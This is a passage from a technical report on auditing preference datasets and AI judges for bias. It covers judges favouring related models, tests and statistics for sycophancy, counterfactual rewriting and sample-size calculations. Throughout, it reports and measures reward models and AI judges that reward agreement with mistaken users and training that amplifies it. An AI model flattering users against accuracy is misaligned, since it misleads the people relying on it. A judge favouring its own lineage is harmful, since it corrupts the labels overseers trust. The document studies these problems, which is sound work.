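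How a student learns from its teacher matters more. When the teachers labelled pairs for DPO but did not write training answers, the score was 5.2%. This is weak evidence that labels alone cause leakage, because rewording the judge's prompt alone moved one Arena-Hard score from 28.7% to 38.7%.

Judges do not seem to need to recognise their own student's writing to favour it. When Li and colleagues asked judges which of two answers came from their own student, the judges were right 30 to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. The answers did contain traces of the teacher, since a small classifier identified which of the three teachers a student had learned from 82.4% of the time. Having another model remove stylistic habits before judging reduced the GPT and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting reduced it to 9.8%. The reductions were smaller for Llama and Gemini. These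 results fit better with judges favouring familiar writing than with judges recognising their student's work.

### What a dataset has to record

In a preference dataset, leakage gives an advantage to any generator that learned from the judge or from a relative of the judge. An auditor who knows only that an answer came from "an open 7-billion-parameter model" cannot look for this. The dataset should record:

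- the exact version of the model that wrote each answer, and of any model that edited it afterwards
- that model's base model and, as far as anyone knows, the models whose output it was trained on
- the exact version of each judge and its full prompt
- each judge's separate vote, with the order in which it saw the answers.

The auditor can then select the pairs in which the judge is related to one author but not the other, and have an unrelated judge relabel a sample of them in both orders. With 400 pairs, the difference between the two judges' win rates has a standard error of about 3.5 points or less, so a gap as large as the 18 points between GPT-4o and Gemini would be obvious. A gap shows that the judges disagree about the related author, but the auditor still needs human votes or questions with known answers to find out which judge is wrong.

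The second item on the list is the hardest to obtain. Li and colleagues note that few developers document which models were used to train which others, and this limited their check of public leaderboards. A classifier like theirs could fill some gaps by using an answer's style to predict which model wrote it, but it needs sample answers from each candidate model.

### Do judges from different families cancel out?

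Wataoka and colleagues suggest combining several judges to reduce self-preference, though they did not test it. Suppose two answers are equally good, and one judge wrote the first and picks it 70% of the time, while two unrelated judges each pick it half the time. If the three vote independently, the majority chooses the first answer 60% of the time, so the vote removes only half the bias. If one of the other judges is a related model that picks it 60% of the time, the majority chooses it 65% of the time. Using only judges unrelated to either model that wrote the answers would give 50%. It is therefore better to assign judges pair by pair, so that no judge rates its own answers or those of a related model, than to add judges to a fixed panel.

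Chen, Wang and colleagues followed this rule when they built their panel from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of which had written the answers. They compared the panel's choices with people's on 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The panel gave the larger model 66% of the wins and people gave it 63%, but the panel and people agreed on only 74% of individual pairs. This supports using unrelated judges, but it does not test whether a mixed panel cancels self-preference, because no judge was scoring its own answers or those of a related model.

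Simple remedies for this bias have had little or inconsistent effect. Li and colleagues tried several on GPT-4, using human votes on pairs in which one answer came from a model related to it. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured the related model than wrongly rejected it. The gap was initially 17.8 points. It was 18.3 after a warning to be impartial, 18.7 after paraphrasing and 15.6 when GPT-4 reasoned first. The only large reduction, to 7.3, came from correcting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of similar comparisons. Reasoning did reduce harmful self-preference in Chen, Wei and colleagues' tests, but with Roytburg and colleagues' control the benefit was inconsistent, and some Qwen models became more biased.

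Judges from different companies can also have similar preferences. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 gave each other's student models nearly the same win rates, so using both as judges would hardly have changed the labels on those answers. Before paying for a second judge, a developer can run both on a few hundred pairs from the dataset and check whether they ever disagree about which answer is better.

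## How can an audit tell whether the labels reward agreement with the user?

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. It depends on what the user believes and whether the user is right, so an auditor can't measure it from the answer alone, as they can with length. For example, "Your proof is correct" is a good answer unless the proof has a gap, in which case it is sycophantic.

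Labels that favour agreement are therefore not necessarily biased. A simple model separates a preference for agreement from a preference for correct answers, using pairs in which exactly one answer agrees with the user:

log-odds(agreeing answer wins) = a + c if the user is right, and a − c if the user is wrong

The judge's preference for correct answers is c, and its preference for agreement is a. For the Olmo 3 data, Blank and colleagues found win rates of 87.3% with true premises and 10.6% with false ones. These rates give c = 2.03 and a = −0.10, so the labels strongly favour correct answers and very slightly disfavour agreement. The calculation assumes that true and false premises are equally easy to recognize.

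Even if an audit finds no sign that the labels reward agreement, a model trained on the data may still give in to a mistaken user. Training on part of this data made one model abandon correct answers more often under pressure.

### The same question with opposite opinions

An auditor can test for sycophancy by changing the user's stated opinion while keeping the answers fixed, much as the swap test for position bias changes only the order of the answers. The auditor takes a question with two defensible answers, A and B, and writes three versions of the prompt, in which the user favours A, favours B or states no opinion. The judge then compares the same two answers under each version, in both orders.

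Suppose answer A wins 75% of the time when the user favours A, 60% when the user states no opinion and 35% when the user favours B. The 60% reflects the judge's own view of the answers, and the 40-point difference between 75% and 35% is the effect of the user's opinion. The test suits only questions where the user's opinion shouldn't affect which answer is better. It doesn't suit a request for book recommendations from a user who dislikes long novels, because a good recommendation should take that into account.

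Researchers have mostly used this design to test what models write, but an auditor can apply the same rules to verdicts. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) classifies a topic as sycophantic if the model agrees with more than 60% of statements on each side, and as opinionated if the two agreement rates differ by more than 40 points. To avoid counting ordinary inconsistency as sycophancy, *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) first looks for topics on which a model takes the same side at least 80% of the time. It then states the opposite preference and counts how often the model switches sides. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses both sides of a moral dispute and counts a model as sycophantic if it absolves both.

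Auditors should test a model specifically as a judge, because its behaviour in conversation may not carry over to judging. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models endorsed a user's counterargument more often when it came as a follow-up message than when they had to evaluate both arguments together. This is mildly reassuring about AI judges, which usually see both answers together. But the conversation a judge reads may contain a user arguing for a position. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reported that the share of responses matching the user's position rose from 22% to 71% during a direct argument. Auditors should therefore test long conversations separately.

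### Correct answers that contradict the user

On a contested topic, an opposite-opinion test can show that the verdict follows the user's opinion, but not that the verdict is wrong. To show that, the auditor needs questions with known answers and pairs in which the correct answer contradicts the user. As with length, the test set should also include the opposite case, in which the user is right. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, also recommends measuring agreement and correctness separately.

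Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran an early version of this test on the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. That reward model was trained on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model preferred a sycophantic answer, which convincingly agreed with the user, to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the user's mistake to the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest of eight groups of misconceptions it chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time.

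Neither figure measures sycophancy alone. The 95% partly reflects a preference for detail and polish, because the bare corrections gave no details, while each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model. Sharma and colleagues ranked the misconceptions by how likely they were to be true according to Claude 2, so the hardest ones were those that a model closely related to the reward model tended to rate as true. The 45% may therefore reflect the same factual mistake rather than a preference for agreeing with the user. Scoring the same answers for a user who states no opinion would separate the two explanations.

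### Regressing the labels on agreement

A regression can look for a reward for agreement in a finished dataset, even if the original judge is no longer available. Sharma and colleagues applied one to 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's human-labelled helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature φ was +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did and 0 if they were equal. The regression then estimated a weight α for each feature:

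Pr(A wins) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

A model that predicted human choices from features of the answers was right on 71.3% of pairs it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature moved an answer's probability of winning more than about 6 percentage points from 50%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone sometimes mattered more. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

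This is reasonable evidence that the labels rewarded agreement, but it does not show that they rewarded it when the user was wrong, because the regression gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong. An auditor can fix this by labelling each user's claim as right or wrong and estimating a separate weight for each group. GPT-4's instructions also covered the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", so an answer that simply did what the user wanted may have counted as a match.

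Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, came closer to this by sorting users' claims by validity. An AI grader classified each claim and placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test items, its verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority 92% of the time. The researchers audited three human-labelled datasets, including Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

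| Users' claims | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The two answers were often equally agreeable. When they differed, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and in Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

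Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. Their conclusion fits the first and third datasets better than Chatbot Arena, where the gap was larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. The invalid group may be small, but even if it had only slightly more than 100 pairs, the table's minimum, its margin of error would be about 15 points, which still leaves a gap above zero. Unlike Sharma and colleagues' regression, these comparisons do not control for other differences between the answers.

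The audit should also report results for each subject separately, because a dataset could reward sycophancy only on physics questions, for example, and an average over all subjects would hide it.

### Instructions that ask for agreement

Labels in a synthetic dataset can reward agreement with the user because the judge's written instructions do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and had Claude Opus write grading instructions for each. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

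For each of 20 values, one small Llama model learned from the scores of a judge told to prioritize that value, and another learned from the scores of a judge told to prioritize the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained for the 20 values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the opposite values and 37.9% for a neutral judge. The 3-point difference between the values and their opposites was small, but it had grown from 0.3 points at step 10 and was in the same direction for all 20 values. With 20 values chosen at random, the direction varied.

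An auditor can start by reading the judge's instructions, which takes little time. If a passage rewards validating the user or discourages correcting them, the auditor can remove it, rerun the judge on pairs in which the user is wrong, and count how many verdicts change.

### When does training amplify agreement?

A reward model that sometimes prefers sycophantic answers does not always make a language model more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers per prompt and kept the one that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest. This made the answers less likely to repeat a user's mistake. But Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes more often as its reinforcement learning progressed.

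Shapira and colleagues derive the condition that decides the direction. Take a prompt in which the user is wrong, and divide the starting model's possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. At the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Let M₁ be the average of e^(r/β) among the agreeing answers and M₀ the average among the correcting ones. If a share p of the starting model's answers agree, the share after training is

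p · M₁ / (p · M₁ + (1 − p) · M₀)

Training makes agreement more common exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. If the starting model never agrees with the mistake, p is zero and training has no agreement to amplify.

When β is large, so that optimization is light, the condition reduces to whether agreeing answers have the higher average reward, but when β is small, the result depends mostly on the highest-scoring answers. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0, while 90% of agreeing answers score −0.1 and the other 10% score 0.5. Agreeing answers then average −0.04, slightly worse than correcting ones. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, training with β = 1 lowers that to 19.7%, but training with β = 0.1 raises it to 79%. A few very persuasive sycophantic answers can therefore make training increase agreement, so an auditor should look at the top of the reward distribution as well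 as the average.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the average reward back to the labels. Only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees and the other corrects the user, directly compare agreement with correction. For each mixed pair, let P be the probability that a labeller prefers the agreeing answer, and define

B = average of log(P / (1 − P)) over the mixed pairs

If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the labels perfectly, answers that agree with the user get the higher average reward exactly when B is positive. If the fit is imperfect, B has to exceed a margin that depends on the size of the errors.

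The agreeing answer's overall win rate can wrongly suggest that optimization will increase agreement. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time against 90% of corrections, but only 1% of the time against the remaining tenth, which are outstanding. They win 54% of mixed pairs, yet B is −0.09, so light optimization reduces agreement. Estimating B requires either several votes per pair, such as the 32 that Banerjee and colleagues collected, or a reward model fitted to the data. Unanimous votes have infinite log-odds, so the auditor has to cap these values, and the cap can affect the result.

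For each prompt in which the user was mistaken, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large sets made sycophancy more common, while on the others it made sycophancy less common. An audit should therefore find out which subjects have prompts where agreement scores higher.

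Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human feedback with explicit rules or AI oversight. Their mathematics gives no reason to prefer AI judges, because the condition is the same whoever supplies the labels. AI judges chose the flattering version of an answer in 75–85% of cases, which suggests that switching to them could make the problem worse.

### Do people reward flattery?

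*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) is the best-known evidence that labels reward agreement with the user. It reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. Participants rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality, and they rated their likelihood of returning about 13% higher after receiving them. The affirming replies also left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

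Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found what looks like the opposite result with about 1,500 participants. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. They talked to an ordinary chatbot before some decisions and, before others, to one with an added instruction to help them feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward. Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though this difference could be due to chance.

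The two results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot, which was already sycophantic, with a more sycophantic version. The share of arguments supporting the participant's initial leaning was 62% for the ordinary chatbot and 77% for the other. If people like being supported but gain little from support beyond the level of current chatbots, that would explain both results. The topics also differed, and learning that you treated a friend badly is more painful than learning that you should save more.

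In both experiments participants rated one conversation at a time, whereas preference labels come from comparing answers. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a more direct comparison, in which 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI and then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them. Those who chose it were more likely than the other participants to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. So users seem to reward sycophancy when asked which AI they want to continue with, and a question about usefulness might produce different labels.

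### Human labels as a standard for AI labels

Auditors often check an AI judge by measuring how well it agrees with people, but this check can miss sycophancy completely. If people and the judge both choose the answer that agrees with the user in 40% of cases where the user is mistaken, the judge shows no bias relative to people, although both are wrong in 40% of those cases. Adding raters does not help if they share a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this can happen when raters work under the same conditions.

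It probably matters whether the rater is also the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that labels are most sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person shares any misconception in the prompt. The conjecture fits the large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, and the thumbs-up ratings that contributed to the GPT-4o rollback. An AI judge rating real conversations did not write the user's messages, but in a synthetic dataset a related model may have written them, and the two models may share mistaken beliefs.

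Independent raters are better but still make mistakes. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of answers, one sycophantic and one that corrected the misconception and explained why, with five people judging each pair. The workers mostly preferred the corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They could not look anything up, so their errors may come more from not knowing the facts than from preferring agreement.

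For factual claims, the standard should be the known answer, or at least the verdict of raters who can check the facts. For moral and personal questions, an auditor can run the opposite-opinion test on people. One group of raters sees the question with the user's opinion removed, a second sees it with an opinion added, and a third sees it with the opposite opinion added. If the raters' verdicts change to match the user's opinion, the human labels have the same bias the auditor is looking for in the AI labels, and the first group's verdicts are the better standard.

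## What can statistical tests on a finished dataset show?

An auditor can test whether the labels are related to any feature that a program or model can detect in an answer, such as a list, an apology or a technical term. The simplest tests need only the finished dataset and show whether answers with the feature tend to win. Stronger tests can show whether the feature is the reason those answers win, but they require a judge or reward model to score new text.

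### Pairs that differ in one feature

A contingency table sorts the pairs by whether the feature appears in the chosen answer, the rejected answer, both or neither. These are invented counts for 10,000 pairs:

| | Rejected answer has a list | Rejected answer has no list |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer has a list | 1,500 | 1,300 |
| Chosen answer has no list | 1,000 | 6,200 |

Only the 2,300 pairs in which exactly one answer has a list provide evidence about a preference for lists. The answer with the list was chosen in 1,300 of them, or 56.5%. If lists had no effect on the labels, it would be chosen in about 1,150, with a standard deviation of 24, so the excess is more than six standard deviations. An auditor who compared only the overall rates would find lists in 28% of chosen answers and 25% of rejected ones, and might dismiss the difference.

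Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes the prompt as a confounder, since a prompt that needs a list needs one in both answers. The answers can still differ in other ways. If only one has a list, it may also be longer, more accurate or from a better generator.

A table for the whole dataset can also hide strong preferences that cancel out. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used preference dataset in which, for part of the data, answers that refuse win on harmful prompts and answers that comply win on harmless ones. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, refusals would win half the time, even though every label depends on whether an answer refuses.

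The same thing may have happened in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), which found refusals in 72–73% of both chosen and rejected answers in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Refusals should be chosen on harmful prompts and rejected on harmless ones, so the overall rates can be equal even if the labels depend on refusals. The rates are also implausibly high, so the detector probably counted many answers that weren't refusals.

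An auditor should make a separate table for each subject and each source of prompts, because patterns can differ between them. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested the six parts of the RewardBench 2 test set separately and found patterns in five, which varied by part. Length and formatting marked the rejected answers in one part, and markdown headers mattered in another. In the safety part, an apologetic refusal had an odds ratio of 161, meaning that the odds of the associated label were 161 times as high when an answer contained such a refusal. This pattern is probably not a bias, since a model should refuse harmful requests.

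### Correlation with the label

For a feature that varies by degree, such as the amount of jargon, the auditor can correlate the difference between the two answers with the label. For a yes-or-no feature, with the answers in random order, the correlation is

r = √d · (2p − 1)

where d is the share of pairs that differ in the feature and p is how often the answer with the feature wins. In the example, d is 0.23 and p is 0.565, so r is only 0.06. If every pair differed, the same preference would give 0.13. A correlation near zero can therefore mean that the labels are nearly indifferent or that few pairs differ.

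Correlation does not remove any of the confounders left in the table. A regression can control for length and other features, but only those that someone has thought to measure.

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used such a regression in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* to study the phrase "rather than", which is about seven times as common in recent language-technology papers as in those from 2019. They examined two datasets with AI labels, UltraFeedback and the 270,000 pairs used to train the Tülu 3 models, and two with human labels. They report that raters favour the phrase.

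A model does not always learn a preference that is present in its training labels. Zamaraeva and colleagues had three versions of Tülu 3 8B write papers from 100 titles and abstracts. The versions came from before preference training, after it, and after a further stage of reinforcement learning. The final version used "rather than" no more often than the first. This is a weak test, however, because all three versions wrote much shorter papers than requested.

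Some datasets record instructions that were assigned at random, which lets an auditor test the effects of those instructions. UltraFeedback gave each generator a randomly chosen principle, such as honesty or helpfulness, and recorded which one. Because the principles were assigned by chance, systematic differences between the resulting answers must come from the instructions. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that an instruction to be honest made the phrase "rather than" more common. This finding identifies one way the phrase gets into the answers, but it doesn't explain why raters like it.

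### Predicting the label without the prompt

An auditor can train a classifier to predict the label from the two answers without the prompt, then test it on unseen pairs. If its accuracy exceeds 50%, something in the answers predicts the label regardless of what the user asked. At least in principle, this rules out relevance to the prompt as the explanation. The auditor does not have to choose a feature to test beforehand.

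The method comes from earlier work on test sets, which *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reviews. In natural language inference, for example, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier that does well after reading only the second sentence must be using clues other than the relation between the two.

The result is harder to interpret for preference data, because an answer can be bad in itself. It may be cut off halfway or contain an addition error, and these are legitimate reasons for a classifier to reject it. Answers also tend to reveal the question, so the classifier may be able to use relevance too. Giving it only style features, as Curci and colleagues did, avoids most of this, but style can still predict quality if the better generator has a recognizable style.

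*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) divides the causes of a preference into a signal that depends on the prompt and an artifact, such as length, that depends only on the answers. If the two always rise and fall together, the labels alone cannot show whether the artifact influenced the preferences, because a model that uses the artifact and one that ignores it fit them equally well, however many pairs there are.

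One test is to give a reward model the same two answers with a different prompt from the dataset. If its preference depended on the original prompt, that preference should weaken or change. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and two of the datasets used to train it. The gaps between the two answers' scores stayed centred on their original values, so the model's preferences apparently depended little on the prompt.

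Mao and colleagues also measure how much of a pair's gap is independent of the prompt. They look for the number g that satisfies

average over prompts of σ(gap − g) = ½

The quantity g is one answer's average advantage over the other across prompts. The average gives more weight to prompts that could plausibly have produced the two answers, since both would be irrelevant to most other prompts. After subtracting g, neither answer has an advantage on average. A large g does not prove bias, because one answer may be better for any reasonable prompt, but it helps auditors choose which pairs to read.

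Liu, Xiong and colleagues used the same idea to repair a dataset by adding pairs that included answers borrowed from other prompts. They labeled an answer to the actual prompt as better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed answers as tied. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, and the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of a model trained with its labels rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. Some of the gain may have come simply from training the reward model to recognize relevant answers.

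Even a strong association between a feature and the label doesn't show that a model will use the feature. Ravuru and Srivastava found ten patterns that predicted the label in a natural-language-inference dataset, then edited each pattern out of the text and checked whether trained classifiers changed their predictions. A BERT classifier relied on nine of the ten patterns and a RoBERTa classifier on six. The one pattern that neither relied on had an odds ratio of 10.

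### Rewriting an answer twice

To find out whether a feature makes an answer win, an auditor needs counterfactual pairs, which are answers that differ only in that feature. Language models can write them, but they often change more than they are asked to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) noticed in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos when changing something else. An auditor who compares the original with the rewrite then attributes the effect of correcting the typos to the feature.

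Their solution is to rewrite the answer a second time, undoing the first change, and to compare the two rewrites. Both have now been through GPT-4o, so both are free of typos. If r is the score, the effect of the feature on one answer is

- r(feature removed, then restored) − r(feature removed), if the original has the feature
- r(feature added) − r(feature added, then removed), if it does not.

The average over all answers is the estimated effect. To test the method, Reber and colleagues used a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and put typos only in the reviews that did. The reward model's scores for one review show how the method works:

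| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. Over the whole set of reviews, the single-rewrite estimate became less accurate as the number of typos increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

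Reber and colleagues prove that the method's estimate is correct on average if two assumptions hold. First, the rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the change. For example, GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when adding the feature as when removing it. Second, the side effects must add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present.

They then applied the method to several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggests. They conclude that the apparent length bias may be mainly an artifact of the simple comparison. This conclusion is a little too strong, because a model that has to lengthen an answer and change nothing else can only add padding, whereas the long answers in a real dataset often contain more information. The test shows that padding has little effect on these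 reward models' scores, but it doesn't show how the scores change when a longer answer also contains more information.

The rewritten answers have no labels, so the auditor has to either have the original judge compare them in both orders or train a reward model on the dataset and use its scores. Rewriting is cheap; Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

Deleting a short phrase may be enough to test its effect on reward model scores. Zamaraeva and colleagues removed the "rather than" clause from sentences and had four reward models score both versions. Since deletion also shortens the sentence, they made a third version with a neutral clause of about the same length. The models favoured the original construction.

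### *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*

Bharadwaj and colleagues combined most of these tests in one study. They examined five features that are often excessive in AI-written answers: length, structure (use of lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They collected 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as one asking whether modern art is "just lazy", and for vagueness they used questions about language-technology research.

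GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to take the feature out again. Three people compared the last two versions, and the majority decided. Four reward models and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared the same versions. The study uses two measures:

- skew = the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with the feature
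- miscalibration = the share of pairs in which its choice differs from that of the human majority.

The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. For lists, the models and people agreed closely. The reward models preferred the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, while the AI judges chose it in 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. With 100 pairs, that last gap is too large to be chance, but position bias could account for part of it, because the paper doesn't mention swapping the order of the two versions.

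The reward models' miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the five features. This figure is harder to interpret than the skew. If a model and the human majority each choose the flattering version half the time, but their choices are unrelated, they have the same skew and a miscalibration of 50%.

The human votes are also noisy. The paper scores agreement as 1 for a unanimous vote and two-thirds for a two-to-one vote, so three people tossing coins would average 75%. Agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. People may well prefer shorter answers overall, but there is no sign that they agreed about particular pairs, and no model could reliably match such votes. Agreement was 85.7% for vagueness, but those three voters were the researchers themselves, who knew what the study was about.

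The structure test may also contain an error. In the appendix, the instruction for removing lists is identical to the one for removing flattery. If this is only a copying error, the test is unaffected, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, both versions of many answers may have contained a list.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated each feature with the choices on these rewritten pairs. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. By the formula above, these correspond to people choosing the version with the feature roughly 44% of the time and the model choosing it roughly 68% of the time. The opposite signs matter more than the difference in size, but the paper's description of the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices as of people's reflects only the size.

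### Did the repair work?

To reduce the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, in some cases with a few hundred ordinary ones. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average distance between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The changes for each feature, in percentage points, were uneven:

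| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

Only the improvements for jargon and vagueness are clearly larger than chance. The method always pushes a model away from the feature, because the answer with the feature is always the rejected one. This helps if the model favors the feature more than people do. The reward models already favored lists about as much as people did, and sycophancy slightly less, so the training pushed them too far on these two features. A developer should first measure how often people prefer answers with each feature, and correct only the features that the model favors more often.

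### Which of the training labels were human?

All four reward models had learned from the Skywork dataset. In the sample of 2,500 pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues drew from it, the structured answer won 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time. They describe these as the choices of human annotators and suggest that training magnified a mild human preference. But Liu, Zeng and colleagues, who built the dataset, list where its 81,973 labels came from:

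| Part | Pairs | Share | What decided the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 59,539 | 73% | ArmoRM, a reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | Ratings by people |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | The rule about refusals |

The list also gives "human" as the annotator for WildGuardMix, but the rule determined the winner in those pairs. Only about 9% of the labels, or some 220 pairs in a sample of 2,500, reflect people's ratings of the answers. The reward models came from a slightly later version of the dataset, so the exact shares may differ.

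The 65.5% therefore mostly reflects the preferences of another reward model, and the four models may have learned those preferences without amplifying any human bias. The comparison on rewritten pairs is unaffected because people cast those votes. An auditor should trace the source of the labels in this way before calling any part of a dataset a human baseline.

### How many pairs does a test need?

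The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. Suppose the answer with the feature really wins a share p of the pairs that differ, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. The number of pairs needed is about

n = (1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

| True win rate | Differing pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
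| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |

A test for bias toward a feature can use only the pairs whose responses differ in that feature. If one pair in ten differs, detecting a two-point shift from 50% takes about 49,000 pairs. By the same formula, a test with 100 pairs, the number people judged for each feature in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, will usually miss a shift of less than about 14 points. The 54.4% for jargon in the training data would be distinguishable from chance only if at least 500 of the 2,500 pairs differed in jargon.

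In very large datasets, by contrast, even a tiny preference can be statistically significant. With 100,000 differing pairs, a win rate of 50.5% is more than three standard deviations from chance. The auditor should therefore decide in advance how large an effect would matter. Ravuru and Srivastava do this by setting a minimum odds ratio as well as a significance level.

Sampling can also miss a bias confined to a few pairs. Suppose 300 pairs in a dataset of 260,000 share such a bias. A random sample of 1,000 will contain none of them about 32% of the time, and three or more only about 11% of the time. The sample would need about 2,600 pairs to have a 95% chance of including at least one. It is better to run detectors that need little compute, such as word counts and pattern searches, over the whole dataset and to keep sampling for tests that need a model or a person.

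### Testing many features at once

If an auditor tests 95 features that have no effect, about five will appear significant at the 5% level, and the chance that at least one will is over 99%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. It prevents most false positives but misses many real effects.

Most auditors can tolerate a few false alarms among the features they report, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits their share. It uses each test's p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the feature had no effect. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 · k/m, and reports the features with the k smallest p-values. On average, at most 5% of the reported features will be false alarms, provided that the tests are independent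 or dependent only in certain ways.

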